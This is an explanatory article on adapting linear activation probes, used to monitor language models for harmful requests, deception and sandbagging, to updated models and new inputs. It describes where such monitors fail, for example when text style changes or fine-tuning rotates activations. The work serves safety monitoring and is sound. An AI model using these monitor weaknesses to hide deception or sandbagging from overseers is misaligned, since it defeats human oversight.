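# Adapting linear safety probes to new models and deployments with little target data

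## What a linear probe is and what changes when it is moved

A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a single score from the numbers a language model produces while processing a text. Developers use these scores to detect things such as harmful requests, deception and personal data in large volumes of traffic. The main advantage of probes is their low cost. The model already computes these numbers to reply, so the probe adds little more than a weighted sum, whereas using a second language model to check every conversation can double the cost.

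Probes began as a tool for analysing what information a network's internal states contain, and they are now also used to monitor production systems for misuse (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). Google has deployed them for this purpose in user-facing versions of its Gemini model (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Anthropic's production-grade defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) starts with a linear probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a heavier classifier (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

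A developer trains a probe on one model and one collection of texts. Later the model is updated or replaced, or users start sending a different kind of text, and the probe's weights may no longer suit the new activations. Adaptation means making the probe work again, usually with few or no labelled examples from the new setting.

### Activations, layers and pooling

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a vector of several thousand numbers. Most probes use the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. The same token has a different activation after layer 20 than after layer 30, so a probe is specific to one layer of one model.

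Developers tend to choose a layer near the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed their layer in advance at 44% of the model's depth. When they later tried ten depths in each of three models, the fixed choice performed almost as well as the best one.

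A text of 500 tokens has 500 activations at the chosen layer, but the monitor must produce one score, so a pooling rule reduces the many to one. The simplest rules use only the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest token score. For detecting high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging and two weighted forms of averaging worked best and that the last token did consistently badly. Sadeghi and Becker, who worked with truthfulness and sentiment, found the last token better than the maximum. Averaging can miss a short harmful passage, since 50 tokens in a document of 5,000 make up only 1% of the average. Taking the maximum can let one stray token trigger the monitor, which is why Cunningham and colleagues smooth scores over a window of neighbouring tokens.

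Averaging and last-token pooling share a useful property: each leaves one vector per text, and the probe's score is linear in that vector. (The average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation.) From here on, h stands for this one vector, and the score is

s = w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each coordinate of h and b is a constant.

### Three ways to choose the weights

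The most direct choice of weights is the difference between the class means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples (say, harmful requests) and μ₀ is the average activation of the negative examples. This requires no optimisation, but it ignores how much activations vary within each class.

The within-class covariance, Σ, records that variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate among texts of the same class, and its other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. Fisher's linear discriminant uses it to correct the mean difference:

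w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

The inverse gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary widely, and more weight to directions in which they vary little.

Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of thousands. Harmless texts average (0, 0) and harmful texts average (2, 2). Within each class the coordinates vary independently, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 16, perhaps because the second also rises with the length of the text. The mean difference is (2, 2), which weights both coordinates equally. The discriminant divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, giving (2/1, 2/16) = (2, 0.125), so the first coordinate gets sixteen times the weight of the second. The average scores of the two classes are 0.97 within-class standard deviations apart with the mean-difference weights and 2.06 apart with the discriminant.

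*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, illustrates the same effect with a truth direction and a second feature that is not orthogonal to it. In this example, the mean difference recovers the truth direction, but the best separating direction tilts away from it to avoid interference from the second feature. The study used the tilted direction only on test data from the same dataset as the training data, and used the plain mean difference on every other dataset. This precaution is sensible because the covariance correction is only as good as the match between the texts used to estimate Σ and the texts the probe will be used on.

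Σ is hard to estimate. With 4,000 coordinates it has about eight million distinct entries, while the mean difference has only 4,000. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal, which gives w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where I is the identity matrix. With a very large λ, w points almost exactly along the mean difference, and a smaller λ keeps more of the covariance correction. Sadeghi and Becker measured probes across this range and found that the best ones had λ close to the average within-class variance per coordinate.

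Logistic regression, the third method, is the most widely used. It treats 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) as the probability that a text is positive and chooses the w and b that make the known labels most probable. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, then with unlimited data it gives the same direction as the discriminant. But when there are more coordinates than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two classes perfectly. Multiplying w by a larger number then keeps improving the fit, so no finite best answer exists. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states exactly when this happens. Developers therefore regularise by adding a penalty on the size of w. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on the few examples nearest to it and may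 differ from the discriminant. Two logistic probes with different penalties can therefore have different directions, and moving them to a new model or deployment can affect them differently.

### From scores to alarms

The standard measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores in the two-coordinate example are normally distributed, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.75 and the discriminant has 0.93. The gap can be as wide in real models. Across three models and two concepts, Sadeghi and Becker measured 0.96 to 0.98 for the best regularised discriminants and 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, on new examples from the datasets used to compute the directions.

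AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Before a probe can flag texts, the developer also has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the probe flags a text. At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the probe flags, and recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day gets 10,000 false alarms, so developers often choose this rate first and accept the recall that comes with it.

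That recall can be low even when the AUROC is high. The discriminant in the example, with its AUROC of 0.93, catches 40% of harmful texts at a 1% false-positive rate and 66% at 5%. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on neutral turns, it detected 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification, and 56.8% at 2%. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues found 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

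Moving a probe can make its threshold unsuitable without changing its AUROC. Suppose the first coordinate of every text, harmful or harmless, is 1 higher in the new setting. All the discriminant's scores rise by the same amount, so their order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 0.93, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold rises from 1% to 9%. Changing b or the threshold corrects this completely, but it can't correct weights that point in the wrong direction, so the two problems need separate measurements.

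### Three kinds of move

The source is the model and data on which the developer trained the probe, and the target is the model or data on which it must now work. A frozen probe is a source probe applied to the target unchanged. To see how much signal the target still holds, researchers often compare the frozen probe with a target-trained reference, a probe trained on plentiful target labels, which a real deployment lacks.

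When a probe is applied to **new inputs to the same model**, any given text still produces the same activation, but the population of texts changes. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on material including medical texts, assistant dialogues and red-teaming prompts. Kramár and colleagues had to handle the shift from short prompts to very long ones and to multi-turn conversations.

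The two-coordinate example shows how such a change can hurt a probe even if the concept stays the same. Suppose the class averages stay at (0, 0) and (2, 2) but the variances swap, so the first coordinate is now the noisy one. The frozen discriminant was fitted to the old noise and still puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate, so its AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.65. The plain mean difference stays at 0.75, now the better of the two. Recomputing the discriminant with the target's covariance restores the AUROC to 0.93.

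Developers update a model by quantising it (storing the weights with fewer bits) to make it cheaper to run, or by fine-tuning it (training it further) to change its behaviour. Neither changes the architecture, so layer 12 before the update corresponds to layer 12 after it, and the vectors have the same length. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that quantisation seldom harmed frozen probes but fine-tuning often did. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, even smaller changes, such as running the model with a different batch size or numerical precision, do not harm probes on prompts.

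A probe's weights cannot be used unchanged on a different model. The activation vectors may have a different number of coordinates, coordinate 17 in one model has no special relation to coordinate 17 in the other, and the layers do not correspond one to one. The scale can also differ by orders of magnitude. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a typical norm of about 10 in one model, 40 in another and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Moving the probe therefore requires a map from one model's activations to the other's.

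The most useful difference between these moves lies in the data they offer for free. When the model changes, a developer can run the same text x through the old model and the new one and obtain two activations that belong together. Nobody has to know whether x is harmful. From enough such pairs the developer can fit a matrix M and a vector c so that

M·h_new(x) + c ≈ h_old(x),

and then apply the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, so a single map could serve every probe at that layer. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between unrelated models on 12,800 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the concepts they were probing.

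New inputs come without pairs, since a short chat message from the training set doesn't correspond to any particular long document in today's traffic. A map can then be fitted only to the target's overall statistics, such as its average activation and its covariance, which constrain it far less than pairs would. If one linear map gives the source data the target's covariance, infinitely many others do too, because one can rescale the source to have equal variance in all directions, rotate it by any angle, and then transform it to have the target's covariance. Sufficiently varied pairs would determine the rotation, but a method that uses only covariances has to assume one.

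A label such as "this request is harmful" describes the text, so it still applies when the model changes. A developer who has kept the original labelled texts can run them through the new model and retrain the probe without any new labelling. Other labels depend on the model's behaviour, so a change of model can make the old labels wrong as well as the old probe weights. Sadeghi and Becker also built a probe for questions a model cannot answer, and they had to take its labels from each model's own answers. A deception probe has the same problem if its examples are a particular model's own lies.

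### Speaker recognition as a source of evidence

Language-model probes are a recent monitoring tool, and studies of how to adapt them are few. Engineers in speaker recognition have worked on a related problem for much longer. In speaker verification, the most relevant task, a system receives a stored recording of a known person (the enrolment utterance) and a new one (the test utterance), and has to decide whether the same person is speaking. Bai and Zhang (2020), in *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning*, describe the usual two-part design. A front-end, nowadays a neural network, turns each recording into a vector, the embedding. A back-end compares the two embeddings and produces a similarity score, and the system accepts the speaker if the score passes a threshold. Results usually come as an equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are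 equally common. (The discriminant in the example above would have an equal error rate of 15%.)

The standard back-end is probabilistic linear discriminant analysis, or PLDA. It treats an embedding as the sum of an overall average, a part that is the same in all recordings of one speaker, and a part that varies from recording to recording with the microphone, the room or the speaker's state. Two covariance matrices describe the variable parts, one for differences between speakers and one for differences within a speaker. They add up:

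total covariance = between-speaker covariance + within-speaker covariance.

PLDA uses the two matrices to calculate how much more probable a pair of embeddings is if one person produced both than if two people did. In *Generalized domain adaptation framework for parametric back-end in speaker recognition*, Wang, Okabe and colleagues (2023) write that training usually uses more than a hundred hours of speech from several thousand speakers, which is too expensive to collect again for every new language or telephone channel. Unlabelled recordings from the new setting are easier to get, but we can estimate only the total variance from them. If one coordinate has a total variance of 5, we cannot tell whether 4 of it separates speakers and 1 is noise, or the reverse, and PLDA should treat those two cases in opposite ways.

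This setup closely resembles probing in three respects. A large network supplies fixed features, a small model built on linear structure does the scoring, and target labels are expensive while unlabelled target data are not. Wang and colleagues note that engineers prefer to adapt the back-end because the same front-end can then serve every deployment, which is also a reason to adjust a probe rather than retrain the language model beneath it. The total covariance of a probe's activations also splits in the same way. If a share π of the texts is positive, the total covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where Σ is the within-class covariance and the second term comes from the difference between the two class averages, Δμ.

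With two classes, that second part lies along a single direction, Δμ. It then follows from the algebra in Sadeghi and Becker that the total covariance gives the same discriminant direction as the within-class covariance. In the two-coordinate example with half the texts harmful, the total covariance has variances of 2 and 17 and a covariance of 1 between the coordinates. Its inverse times (2, 2) again puts sixteen times as much weight on the first coordinate. Unlabelled target data is therefore enough for the whole covariance correction, provided the target's mean difference is known. This does not work for PLDA, because speakers differ from each other in many directions at once.

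PLDA also has a harder task than a probe. A probe separates two classes it has already seen, whereas PLDA has to learn how voices vary in general, because new users enrol after the system is built and most of the people it will compare are absent from its training data. The amounts of data in speaker-recognition studies therefore do not convert into a label budget, the number of labelled target examples available for adapting a probe. Ten speakers with twenty recordings each make 200 labelled recordings, which give a fair amount of evidence about variation within a speaker but very little about variation between speakers, because there are only ten speakers. Ten labelled texts for a probe give ten activations, perhaps five in each class. These are enough for a rough estimate of the mean difference but far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with millions of entries. Speaker recognition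 can suggest which adaptation methods to try on a probe, but the number of labels those methods need has to come from experiments on probes.

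## Finding out why a moved probe fails

A moved probe can fail in four ways, and each needs a different repair. Its threshold may be wrong even though it still ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. Its weights may point in a direction that poorly separates the target's harmful and harmless texts. They may point the opposite way, so that harmful texts usually score below harmless ones. Or the target's activations may not encode the distinction in a form that a linear probe can detect.

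A software error can look like any of these, so it is worth ruling out first. If the new code is correct, using it to run some of the original texts through the original model should reproduce the original scores. Yen (2026) warns in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* that even an accidentally duplicated start-of-text token can change what a probing experiment seems to show.

### Comparing the frozen probe with a target-trained reference

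The main test compares the frozen probe's AUROC with that of a reference probe trained on target data, using the same layer and pooling rule. Both AUROCs are computed on the same labelled target texts, and the reference probe is scored only on texts left out of its training.

| Fault | Frozen probe on the target | Target-trained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold off, ranking intact | AUROC close to the reference, but a false-positive rate far from the intended one | High AUROC |
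| Direction moved | AUROC above 0.5 but clearly below the reference | High AUROC |
| Direction reversed | AUROC well below 0.5 | High AUROC |
| Signal missing | AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 |

A little algebra shows why these two numbers go so far. Let Δμ and Σ now be the mean difference and the within-class covariance of the target. The frozen weights w put the average scores of the two classes

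d = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

within-class standard deviations apart. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it falls below 0.5 exactly when w·Δμ is negative. The best weights for the target are w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ, and they achieve the largest possible separation, d*. Replacing Δμ by Σw* in the formula gives

d = ρ d*,

where ρ is the correlation, among texts of the same class, between the frozen probe's scores and the best probe's scores. So d* measures how much signal the target holds, and ρ measures how much of it the frozen probe captures. If d* is near zero, the signal is missing. If d* is large, a low ρ means that the direction has moved and a negative ρ means that it is reversed. If both are high, only the threshold can be at fault.

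In the two-coordinate example with swapped variances, d* stayed at 2.06 but ρ fell to 0.26, so the AUROC dropped to 0.65 and recomputing the weights restored it. For a reversal, suppose the variances stay at 1 and 16 but harmful texts in the target average (−1, 4) instead of (2, 2). The frozen weights (2, 0.125) then have ρ = −0.51 and an AUROC of 0.30. Flipping their sign raises the AUROC only to 0.70 because the two weights are still in the wrong proportion, while recomputing them on the target raises it to 0.84.

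Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, measured almost the same correlation in Llama-3.3-70B, using the covariance of all test texts instead of the within-class covariance. They trained probes on different kinds of true and false statements and on several kinds of lying, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The correlation explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, while the ordinary cosine between the weight vectors, which ignores the covariance, explained 56%. In the reversal example above, the ordinary cosine of −0.95 would suggest that the two probes are almost exact opposites, but flipping the probe only gets it to an AUROC of 0.70. Calculating the correlation requires a target-trained probe, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one without target labels.

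After a model update, the developer can train the reference probe for this comparison on the stored labelled texts, unless their labels depend on the model's own behaviour. New inputs need new labels, and the handful a developer has won't train a useful reference. Published comparisons on similar data are then the best guide to which fault to expect.

### When the two AUROCs mislead

A low reference score is weak evidence that the signal is missing, because the reference may have had too few examples or used an unsuitable layer or pooling rule. A developer should try other layers and pooling rules before giving up on a target.

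A high reference score can mislead too, because the reference probe may be detecting something easier than the concept. Yen changed a year in each of a set of biographies, then had a language model split them into single claims. The probe was supposed to detect claims in which the model had replaced the altered year with the true one from memory. Probes trained directly on these claims had AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. But equally simple probes had an AUROC of 1.00 at telling apart two versions of the biographies, which has nothing to do with the conflict between the altered year and the model's memory. On such small and regular datasets, a linear probe can pick up almost any difference between two groups of texts.

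The frozen probe's own AUROC needs a similar check. On one of Yen's comparisons, with 108 claims in one class and 62 in the other, 95% of randomly drawn directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 at the last layer. That spread is far too wide to be sampling error. A random direction almost always has some component along the mean difference, with either sign, and Yen suggests that the directions in which activations vary most may happen to separate these claims. A frozen probe with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks those texts well, but a random direction might too, so the result gives little reason to expect the same on the next batch. Scoring the texts with a thousand random directions shows whether the probe's AUROC is unusually high. Yen's frozen probe reached 0.98 at the last layer, the only layer where it beat random directions after a correction for trying 21 layers, and even that result depended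 on how Yen drew the random directions.

The way the data are split can also make a probe appear reversed. Yen's training data contained pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%.

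### Damage limited to the threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used refitting to identify the mildest fault, in which only the threshold is wrong. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts on openly available models and applied them unchanged to later releases, including chat versions of base models. They attribute the failure to the threshold alone if the false-positive rate is off but refitting the probe on the updated model changes its AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01. The median change was 0.002, though they wrote down the rule only after they had the result.

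The frozen probes also kept nearly all of their ranking ability. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the AUROC moved by at most 0.006. But in 11 of them, the false-positive rate at the old threshold rose or fell by at least a factor of two, which a check of the AUROC alone would have missed.

### How often model updates damage a probe

Duan's June 2026 benchmark covers a wider range of updates. It uses two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four monitors: probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusal. The refusal probe is meant to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Each monitor had at most 1,000 labelled texts, 70% of them for training. Duan trained probes on the last token of the prompt at six layers, with five random subsamples of the training data at each layer, and then froze the probes.

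Duan then tested twelve updates, five of which were forms of quantisation. The other seven used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model with little compute by leaving its original weights unchanged and training small extra matrices, called an adapter. Duan trained one adapter for general instructions, one for safety and one for privacy, and tested each both separate from the model's weights and merged into them. The last update was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already quantised to four bits.

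One combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample makes a cell. The full grid has 2,880 cells, but three of the quantised formats were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan fixed three criteria before the full run:

- A cell is eligible if the probe's AUROC before the update is at least 0.75, so that there is a working monitor to damage.
- A big drop is a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more.
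- An operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, wherever the probe started.

All 2,520 completed cells were eligible.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
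| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning holds at any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, not just at 0.05. Across that range, the failure rate stays below 7% for quantisation as a whole and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Nearly the same cells fail whether or not the adapter is merged, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the model is served. Duan's explanation is that quantisation is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint and can rotate the internal coordinates. The benchmark doesn't test that explanation directly.

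Results vary almost as much between monitors as between updates. Big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Two of the three LoRA adapters changed how the model handles safety or privacy, yet the refusal probe held up well, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. The personal-data probe also started with a lower median AUROC (0.85, against 0.99 for refusal). That puts it closer to the 0.70 line and partly explains why 28% of its cells were operational failures and none of the refusal cells were.

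A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in recall at the low false-positive rates where monitors operate. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Many of these probes would pass Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to find out whether the signal had been lost or its direction had moved. The retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had dropped from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to 0.948. So in the typical case the signal had survived and its direction had moved, which is also why Duan could repair probes without labels by mapping the new activations back to the old ones.

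These percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. The five subsamples overlap heavily and share a test set, and the merged adapters are copies of the separate ones. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight separately trained adapters, four for each model. Repeating the safety adapter with three random seeds changed the median loss by at most 0.024, which is reassuring about that adapter but isn't evidence about other models.

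Shire and Kim found much less damage from the same technique. Across nine LoRA runs on one Mistral model, their median change in AUROC was −0.009, a quarter of Duan's, and at the layer they had selected, none of the nine probes met Duan's criteria for damage. They can't say why, because the two studies differ in model, data, task, amount of fine-tuning and probe design. Shire and Kim averaged over tokens, trained their probes on more examples and reported the layer that had worked best before the update, while Duan used the last token and pooled six layers. A developer should therefore treat Duan's 43 to 54% as a reason to retest after every fine-tune, not as an estimate of how often their own probe will be damaged.

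### Predicting which probes to recheck

A company with many monitors and many fine-tuned versions of a model may not have time to retest every combination. Duan therefore trained a predictor that estimates the change in AUROC before anyone has tested the updated model. Its inputs fall into four groups:

- facts about the cell, such as the model, the monitor, the kind of update and the layer
- the quality of the original probe, including its AUROC and its recall at fixed false-positive rates
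- measures of how fragile the probe is likely to be, such as how far its AUROC lies above the eligibility line
- the geometry of the original activations, such as the distance between the class averages and the ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

Standard regression methods, including random forests and gradient-boosted trees, use these to predict the drop for each cell. The developer then retests the cells with the largest predicted drops first.

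Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the drops is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. Duan compared them with the best of eight lookup tables, which predict the average drop of similar past cells. To imitate a new situation, Duan left out one update, monitor, model or family of updates at a time and predicted the drops in its cells from the rest.

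| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The lookup tables already predict well, so the kind of update, the monitor and the layer explain most of the predictable variation. The predictor helps most with an unfamiliar family of updates and least with an unfamiliar model, as expected with only two models to learn from. When there was time to retest only 30% of cells, using its ranking to choose them caught as many as 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using a lookup table or a random order.

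The ranking helps set priorities, but Duan is clear that it can't replace retesting. It also requires a record of measured drops from earlier updates. With a single probe and a few hundred stored texts, retesting takes one pass through the new model and is simpler than building a predictor. The ranking is more useful when retesting takes a lot of work, for instance when labels depend on the model's own behaviour and people have to judge new responses after each update.

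### Moved and reversed directions on new inputs

Deception probes provide the clearest evidence of how probes perform on new inputs. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on more realistic deception, where they reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The datasets include roleplay (the model plays a character who may lie), insider trading (it may conceal an illegal trade) and sandbagging (it deliberately answers test questions badly).

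*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) compares frozen and target-trained probes on these datasets with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The frozen probe, trained on roleplay at layer 15, had an AUROC of 0.61 on sandbagging, while the target-trained probe had 0.87. On reports that conceal insider trading, the figures were 0.71 and 0.94. The target-trained probe was restricted to the 100 directions in which the roleplay activations vary most, so those directions hold most of the signal, but the frozen probe uses it badly.

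A change of style alone can make a probe fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data and collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles brought them back to about 0.98 on unseen styles, so the signal was still present in the activations. The problem is not limited to linear probes. Anthropic fine-tuned whole language models to say whether they had lied, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie to between 0.70 and 0.75 on unfamiliar ones.

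A moved probe sometimes ranks responses in reverse. In a test on five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on the roleplay responses had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. The test used the response texts from the 70B model, a layer 27.5% of the way through each network, and the average over all response tokens. Standard errors were below 0.02, so chance can't explain the result. Multiplying the scores by −1 gives AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84. Probes trained on the sandbagging data itself reached 0.99 to 1.00, so the signal was present. The results do not contradict those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose model was many times larger.

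The reversal depends on details of the setup. The lowest AUROC, 0.157, comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the same model in which Yoo and Skapars found 0.61 for the same pair of datasets at a deeper layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, averaging over the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.22, while averaging over its last four tokens gave 0.58. Format probably contributes, since roleplay responses are free dialogue and sandbagging responses are structured multiple-choice answers, but removing the formatting tags did not help. Replacing each response with one fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer raised the whole-response AUROC to 0.43, but this also removed the model's reasoning, so the cause is still unknown.

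A further experiment by Yoo and Skapars suggests how a reversal can arise. They took the directions that a target-trained probe relied on most for sandbagging, then fitted the weights for those directions on roleplay data. This probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. Some of the features that separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets must therefore have opposite signs in the two.

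The labels may explain another failure. Ying and colleagues told a model to play a dishonest person and labeled its true statements as lies, because they broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, presumably because it had partly learned to flag truth. Before flipping such a probe, a developer should check whether "deceptive" means the same thing in both datasets.

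### Why choosing the sign needs labels

It is tempting to treat an AUROC of 0.2 as a good probe with a wrong sign. But calculating the AUROC already requires labels, and the unlabelled scores can't replace them. If a share π of the texts is deceptive, the distribution of all scores is

p(s) = π p₁(s) + (1 − π) p₀(s),

where p₁ and p₀ are the distributions for deceptive and honest texts. Exchanging the names of the two classes, and π with 1 − π, leaves p(s) exactly the same. Two clearly separated groups of scores would show that the probe has found some difference, but not which group is deceptive. If deception is known to be rare, the smaller group is the natural guess, but that group could just as well be an unusual format or language.

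A few labelled texts are enough to determine the probe's sign if the reversal is strong. If the flipped probe has an AUROC of 0.8, it correctly ranks a random pair of one deceptive and one honest text 80% of the time, and it correctly ranks the majority of five independent pairs 94% of the time. When the AUROC is close to 0.5, the sign is much harder to determine but also matters less. Reporting the sign that scores better on the test set is a mistake, because it makes a random direction with an AUROC of 0.1 look like a probe with 0.9.

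Even with the right sign, a flipped probe can perform well below one trained on target labels (0.73–0.84 versus 0.99–1.00). Part of that gap may be illusory, because in the sandbagging data the question set an item came from is enough on its own to predict its label with an AUROC of 0.946. A target-trained probe could exploit this without detecting any deception.

### Why near-perfect transfer can be misleading

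Some studies find no such difficulties, but their probes may be detecting something other than lying. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on each of the other two. All six AUROCs were 1.000. However, every lie came from a prompt with the same roleplay opening, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so a probe that detected only the opening would also score 1.000. Nyoma points this out and treats the result with caution.

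In the algebra above, the template adds the same large difference between the class averages to both the source and the target. Both d* and ρ are then high, so comparison with a target-trained reference can't expose the problem, which shows up only on a target without the shared template.

Nyoma ran such a test by replacing the roleplay with a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The average AUROC between the two formats was 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 between families. The probes had therefore learned more than the wording of one prompt, though they no longer scored perfectly. The lie prompts were longer, so length was another shared clue. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equal length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler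 itself strongly changes Phi-3's activations, so this test doesn't show whether the original probe depended on length or the padding broke it.

A better design gives both classes the same prompt. In the sycophancy data of Ying and colleagues, the honest and dishonest examples in each pair share a question and an invented user biography, and differ only in the answer the user prefers and the model's reply. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements transferred well to one another's data, but had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on these pairs. Probes trained on the pairs themselves exceeded 0.95, so the model does represent the difference, but in a direction that the other probes had not found.

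## Training the first probe so that it needs less adaptation

A probe learns whatever separates the classes in its training texts, so a developer can prevent some failures before any target data exist by choosing those texts well. The simplest measure is to train on several datasets instead of one. A feature such as text length may correlate with the positive class in one dataset and the negative class in another, in which case the two effects cancel.

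Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class. The first represents harmfulness and the second rises with text length. Harmless texts average (0, 0) in both datasets. Harmful texts average (2, 3) in dataset A and (2, −3) in dataset B, where they are shorter than harmless ones. A discriminant probe fitted to A alone has weights (2, 3) and an AUROC of 0.99 on A but 0.16 on B. If the probe is instead fitted to equal numbers of texts from both datasets, the mean difference is (2, 0), so it gives length no weight and has an AUROC of 0.92 on each dataset.

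This works only if the clue differs between the datasets. All the lies Nyoma collected shared one roleplay opening, so pooling the three subjects would have left that clue in place.

### Pooling datasets for one task

In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of pooling on Gemma-3-4B. Before the model writes anything, their probes predict whether its answer to a question will be wrong. Each probe takes as input the last prompt token's 2,560-dimensional activation at one layer.

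The questions come from nine medical collections, ranging from health-agency pages to exam questions and patient forums, and five reading-comprehension collections. The model answers the medical questions from memory, while each reading question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Each collection has about 420 questions for training and validation and 130 for testing. A second language model marked the medical answers against references, and a reading answer counted as wrong if it shared too few words with the reference.

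To test pooled training, the researchers left out one collection at a time, trained on all the others from the same task and tested on the one left out. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Training data and method | Medical | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| One collection, tested on itself | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One collection, tested on another | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other collections, 2,560 coordinates | 0.627 | 0.763 |
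| All other collections, 250 random coordinates | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| All other collections, best selection of 250 coordinates | 0.689 | 0.807 |
| All other collections, 2,560 coordinates, early stopping | 0.691 | 0.795 |

A probe trained on one collection lost an average of 0.066 when moved to another medical collection and 0.051 when moved to another reading collection. Scores for individual medical pairs ranged from 0.378 to 0.808, so a developer with only one source dataset could get lucky or end up with a reversed probe.

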